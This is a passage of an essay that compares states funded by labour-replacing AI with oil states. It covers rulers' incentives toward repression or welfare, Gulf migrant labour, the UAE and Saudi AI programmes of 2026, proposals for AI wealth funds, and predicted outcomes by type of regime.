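Foreign patrons would gain influence over states that import AI. The National notes that Saudi Arabia and the UAE both need American export approval for advanced chips. A patron able to switch off a ruler's AI-run police force would have more power over him than Britain ever had over Oman's sultans. Whether this helped ordinary people would still depend on what the patron wanted. The United States and China develop their own AI, so they would have no patron to restrain them.

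That leaves the ruler's own aims, kind or cruel. At present, his need for money, supporters and public order limits how far he can pursue them.

### When repression and welfare are both cheap

The earlier example of a ruler choosing between welfare and repression shows how much could depend on his aims. He collects 100 and faces a 30 per cent chance of overthrow if he does nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI lets him cut that chance to 1 per cent by spending 5 on repression. Repression is then worth 95 × 0.99 = 94.05. Suppose AI also makes medicine, teaching and food so cheap that welfare costs him 2 instead of 20 and still cuts the chance to 5 per cent. Welfare is then worth 98 × 0.95 = 93.1.

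| Situation | Do nothing | Repression | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, as before | 70 | 67.5 | 76 |
| AI makes only repression cheap | 70 | 94.05 | 76 |
| AI makes only welfare cheap | 70 | 67.5 | 93.1 |
| AI makes both cheap | 70 | 94.05 | 93.1 |

If only repression becomes cheap, people are in serious trouble, because a ruler would give up 18.05 by choosing welfare instead. If welfare becomes cheap too, he would give up only 0.95. He will then share only if he values his people's welfare at more than that, whether out of affection, religion or a wish to be admired. The costs matter as much as the ruler's aims. If repression cost 6, it would be worth 93.06 to him, and even a selfish ruler would choose welfare.

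A larger income changes the choice. If the ruler collects 1,000 and the costs stay the same, repression is worth 985.05 and welfare only 948.1, because welfare's 5 per cent risk now means a much larger expected loss. He could also do both. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, doing both is worth 983.07, just 1.98 less than repression alone. A very rich ruler who cares a little about his people would keep them comfortable and watch them closely.

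A state may spend little on welfare even when it could easily afford more. In 2024, Equatorial Guinea's government could have doubled its social spending for about 13 per cent of its oil and gas revenue.

People would also need each later ruler to care about them. If each ruler has an 80 per cent chance of caring enough, the chance that five in a row do is only 33 per cent. The Intelligence Curse similarly objects to letting any single actor, even a benevolent one, dominate the world with AI, because nobody could fix the problem if a bad successor took over.

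### Machines and Gulf migrants

The Gulf states resemble a state run on AI in their workforce as well as their revenue. In a footnote, Drago and Laine compare AI to a billion immigrants who appear overnight and are smarter, faster and cheaper than the people already there. For decades, Kuwait and Qatar have had immigrant workers who cost less than citizens.

Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens live comfortably under this arrangement, which is some evidence that people the economy doesn't need can avoid destitution. But most of them never lost a private career to a migrant. Their families went from poverty to government jobs as the oil money arrived. An accountant replaced by AI would lose her salary and still have a mortgage, so the government would have to find much more money just to leave her no worse off. She would also be angrier than someone who had never had the salary, and her anger might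 help her while protest still worked.

Kuwait also has very few people to support. Its oil exports came to about $23,000 per resident in 2022. To match that, the United States would need about $7.8 trillion of AI income a year for its 340 million people, or roughly a quarter of its present GDP. That is conceivable if machines do nearly all the work, since Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60 per cent. But it would require a much heavier tax on AI than any government has introduced.

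A migrant builder in Doha is too poor to compete with Qataris for much. AI systems, however, need land, energy and raw materials, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the systems could outbid people for these, making necessities unaffordable while the economy grows.

Migrant workers might do worst. If robots could build and clean, Gulf governments could send most of them home without citizens noticing much difference. Families in countries such as India, Nepal and the Philippines would bear the loss, and their governments might have no AI income to compensate them with.

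### Objections to the comparison with oil

Rivals can build their own AI models, unlike oil fields, so competition could push the price of AI down towards its cost and leave little rent to collect. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have earned tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions of their investors' money. Anthropic claimed a profit for the second quarter of 2026, though many industry watchers doubt it.

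AI can make workers unnecessary without making its developers rich. Suppose a model does $100 worth of office work using $10 of computing. If the developer can charge $90, it gets most of the gain. If competition cuts the price to $12, the developer's customers get most of it, and the government can tax them instead. Owners of land, power stations and chips may also do well. Competition could spread the income among more people, but it doesn't give the office workers their bargaining power back.

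Drago and Laine think AI is worse than oil in one respect, because it doesn't run out. But the prospect of running out did little to make the rulers of Equatorial Guinea or Dubai depend on their citizens' work, so this difference may be small. AI also needs constant investment, since chips become outdated within a few years. Their more worrying point is that AI keeps improving. A state that runs on AI could need fewer people every year, whereas a barrel of oil replaces no more soldiers today than it did in 1986.

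Oil states sell to foreigners, who have money whatever happens to the local population. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it isn't obvious who would buy its output. The Intelligence Curse answers that states, companies and rich individuals have projects of their own, and could trade computing power, energy and robots with each other while selling little to anyone else.

Companies that sell to the public might want people to have money, but this gives citizens only weak protection. If a company pays $100 in tax to fund benefits and gets it all back in sales, it still loses what it spent making the goods, perhaps $60. It profits from the benefits only if other companies pay for them.

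A more hopeful objection is that an economy full of capable machines could support everyone with a tiny part of its income. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would lessen the harm, but argue that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point. They also expect a state that taxes AI to pay its citizens an income to fall behind states that don't.

How far a state falls behind by paying its citizens depends on what the payments cost. Suppose an economy grows by 10 per cent a year if it reinvests all its AI income, and proportionately less if it reinvests less. After 20 years, a state that spends 20 per cent of that income on its people will be about 31 per cent smaller than one that spends nothing, while a state that spends 2 per cent will be about 4 per cent smaller. Expensive welfare would therefore severely weaken a state's position against its competitors, but cheap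 welfare would hardly affect it.

The resource curse is also less certain than writers on AI tend to assume. Drago and Laine write that countries rich in resources tend to end up with worse institutions, but researchers still disagree about this. The history of oil states therefore can't prove or refute the claim that AI would have a similar effect. Oil has done less damage than the theory predicts, and one reason may be that oil states still need human soldiers and officials, which a state that runs on AI might not.

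Drago and Laine also cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons shape societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron later armed whole infantries, after which power spread and inequality fell. If this is right, autonomous weapons could reverse the change. But iron weapons did not always spread power. Assyria conquered much of the Middle East with large armies that carried them, yet it remained an absolute monarchy.

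### Oil states and AI in late 2026

Labour-replacing AI was still a prospect in late 2026. AI had changed much office work, but most people in rich countries who wanted a job had one, and no government ran its army or police without people. Drones caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025, but people piloted most of the drones, and both sides still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

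The UAE has some of the most ambitious plans for AI in government. In May 2026 it introduced four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) reports an official goal of moving half of all government services and operations to AI within two years. The state oil company, ADNOC, already runs more than 115 agents.

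Abu Dhabi is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) to create what it calls the world's first AI-native government by 2027. One official said it would rely "entirely" on AI by then, according to Emirates 24/7's *Abu Dhabi aims to become the world's first fully AI-powered government*. The reported uses are more modest, with over 100 across more than 40 government bodies and another 200 planned, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to take AI government ambitions to GITEX 2026*. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that the emirate's public services app uses AI to process 95 per cent of requests and renews some licences without anyone having to ask. WAM is the state news agency, so these are the government's own claims.

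At Abu Dhabi's food safety authority, AI compares applications to import food with thousands of policy documents. Complex cases that used to take a few days to a week now take minutes, but an official still makes the decision, according to The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). In Gulf News' *AI Everything Abu Dhabi*, the head of the emirate's digital services said that people will continue to oversee decisions where fairness, accountability or public confidence is at stake. A government could change that policy fairly easily once AI was doing the rest of the work.

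Abu Dhabi says it wants humans and agents to work together, and is training its existing staff. WAM's *Department of Government Enablement records landmark year under AI-native vision* (2026) projects 5,000 new jobs from the strategy. This is more believable in the Gulf than elsewhere, because a government that already hires citizens it doesn't strictly need has little reason to dismiss them when software takes over their tasks. Young people seeking their first job may be more exposed. The official in charge of the programme told The National that AI would give departments the capacity of a far larger staff while they kept their "core workforce", which leaves open how many new people they would hire.

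Gulf governments are also using oil money to become suppliers of computing. Humain, a Saudi AI company, plans about 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The state oil company Aramco bought 49 per cent of Humain on 1 November, and the sovereign wealth fund kept the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain's latest agreement with the chip maker Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts, less than 3 per cent of the 2030 target.

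The UAE is building a 5-gigawatt AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. Its AI minister put the cost at more than $30 billion, 50% more than the previous spring's estimate (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026). Officials expected the first 500 megawatts to start operating before the end of 2026 (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

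These projects resemble oil in that their customers are largely foreign and they employ few people. An unnamed American client will take 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts, and a foreign cloud company has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 more at another site. But an oil exporter already has something the world wants to buy. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) points out that Humain needs tenants to justify its spending. It also needs foreign chips and Washington's permission to import them. For now, Gulf states are mostly spending oil income on buildings and electricity for other people's AI.

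### Funds and dividends

Like Norway, Alaska has an oil fund, but since 1982 it has also paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. American politicians and companies have begun to propose similar arrangements for AI.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue hand over half of their stock. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* puts the fund at about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of it a year would give each American about $1,030 annually. OpenAI has suggested that every leading American developer give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*. If that fund covered the same companies as Sanders's and paid out at the same rate, each person would get about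 $100 a year. Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was in talks with the government about its own stake.

Neither amount would replace a wage. The $350 billion a year from Sanders' fund is about 2 per cent of what American workers now earn. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the shares would be worth far more if AI took over most work. Norway's fund invests abroad so that the country depends less on oil, whereas an AI fund would put all its money into one industry. This could help people who fear losing their jobs to AI, since the dividends would grow when they needed them.

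None of these funds would do much to bind an autocrat. Even Alaska's constitution, which prevents politicians from spending its fund's principal, doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, though Alaskans could at least vote against him.

The World Bank supported a pipeline in Chad on condition that the government spent most of its oil revenue on areas such as health and education and saved a tenth for future generations. Exports began in 2003. By early 2006 President Idriss Déby's government had abolished the savings fund and added security to the list of approved spending. The Bank suspended its loans, but in 2008 high oil prices let Chad repay the Bank early, which freed it from the conditions. Hugo Chávez similarly changed the rules of Venezuela's savings fund and then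 emptied it. Kuwait has had a fund since the 1950s, but it has lasted because the ruling family wanted to keep it, and Kuwaitis who lose their citizenship can't take a share with them.

A fund can even help a would-be autocrat. Under Sanders' bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the government's voting shares to block companies' decisions about AI. A president whose party did whatever he wanted would gain half the votes in every large AI company. Assets in foreign custody would be harder to seize. Shares in individual accounts would be harder to misuse in this way, though a ruler who controlled the police could still force people to sign them over.

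Drago and Laine would prefer to build technology that keeps people economically useful, so that governments continue to need them. That need is a better safeguard than a fund because a ruler couldn't abolish it by decree. But it is much less clear that such technology can exist once AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people.

### What to expect from different regimes

The predictions below cover the first 20 years after labour-replacing AI arrives. They are based on the assumptions that people remain in control of the AI and that, except where noted in the table, the state gets a large income from it. Oil states offer no evidence on whether people will remain in control. The percentages are rough judgements.

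| Regime today | Prediction | Confidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy with strong courts and civil service, such as Norway | Most citizens keep a good standard of living and fair elections continue | 60% | Courts may be unable to stop a government that controls AI police |
| Democracy with weak checks, such as Venezuela in 1998 | The governing party ends fair elections | 60% | Opponents may win office before it controls the machines |
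| Rich monarchy with few citizens, such as Kuwait or the UAE | Citizens stay comfortable with little political say, and most migrants leave | 75% | Each new ruler has to care about citizens |
| Narrow kleptocracy, such as Equatorial Guinea | Most people stay poor and the ruler becomes harder to remove | 75% | AI may make health care so cheap that even a negligent ruler allows it |
| Autocracy that relies on its workers, such as China | People receive a modest income under much closer surveillance | 55% | No oil state has had so many people to support |
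| Poor country with little AI income | Living standards fall as exports and migrants' wages disappear | 60% | Cheap AI services may make up for the lost income |

The prediction for the Gulf monarchies is among those made with the most confidence because it involves the least change. Their citizens already live under rulers who don't need their work. AI would mainly make those rulers more secure, which would remove one reason for generosity but leave habit, family feeling and the desire for prestige.

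China is the most uncertain case among the autocracies. Its government needs skilled workers now and has spent heavily on schools and infrastructure, so AI would remove more of its present reasons for looking after people than it would in Kuwait. The Chinese state is also effective enough to deliver benefits cheaply, and its leaders have long presented rising living standards as proof of their right to rule. The benefits could last if the leaders believe that themselves, but if they only fear unrest, they might cut benefits once surveillance can prevent it.

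Strong democracies have more to lose than the table suggests, because their citizens would be giving up effective influence over the government. The 60 per cent estimate is for prosperity and fair elections together, and the estimate for prosperity alone would be perhaps 75 per cent. Much would depend on whether parliaments and courts gained their own control over AI in the police and army while those forces were still mostly human.
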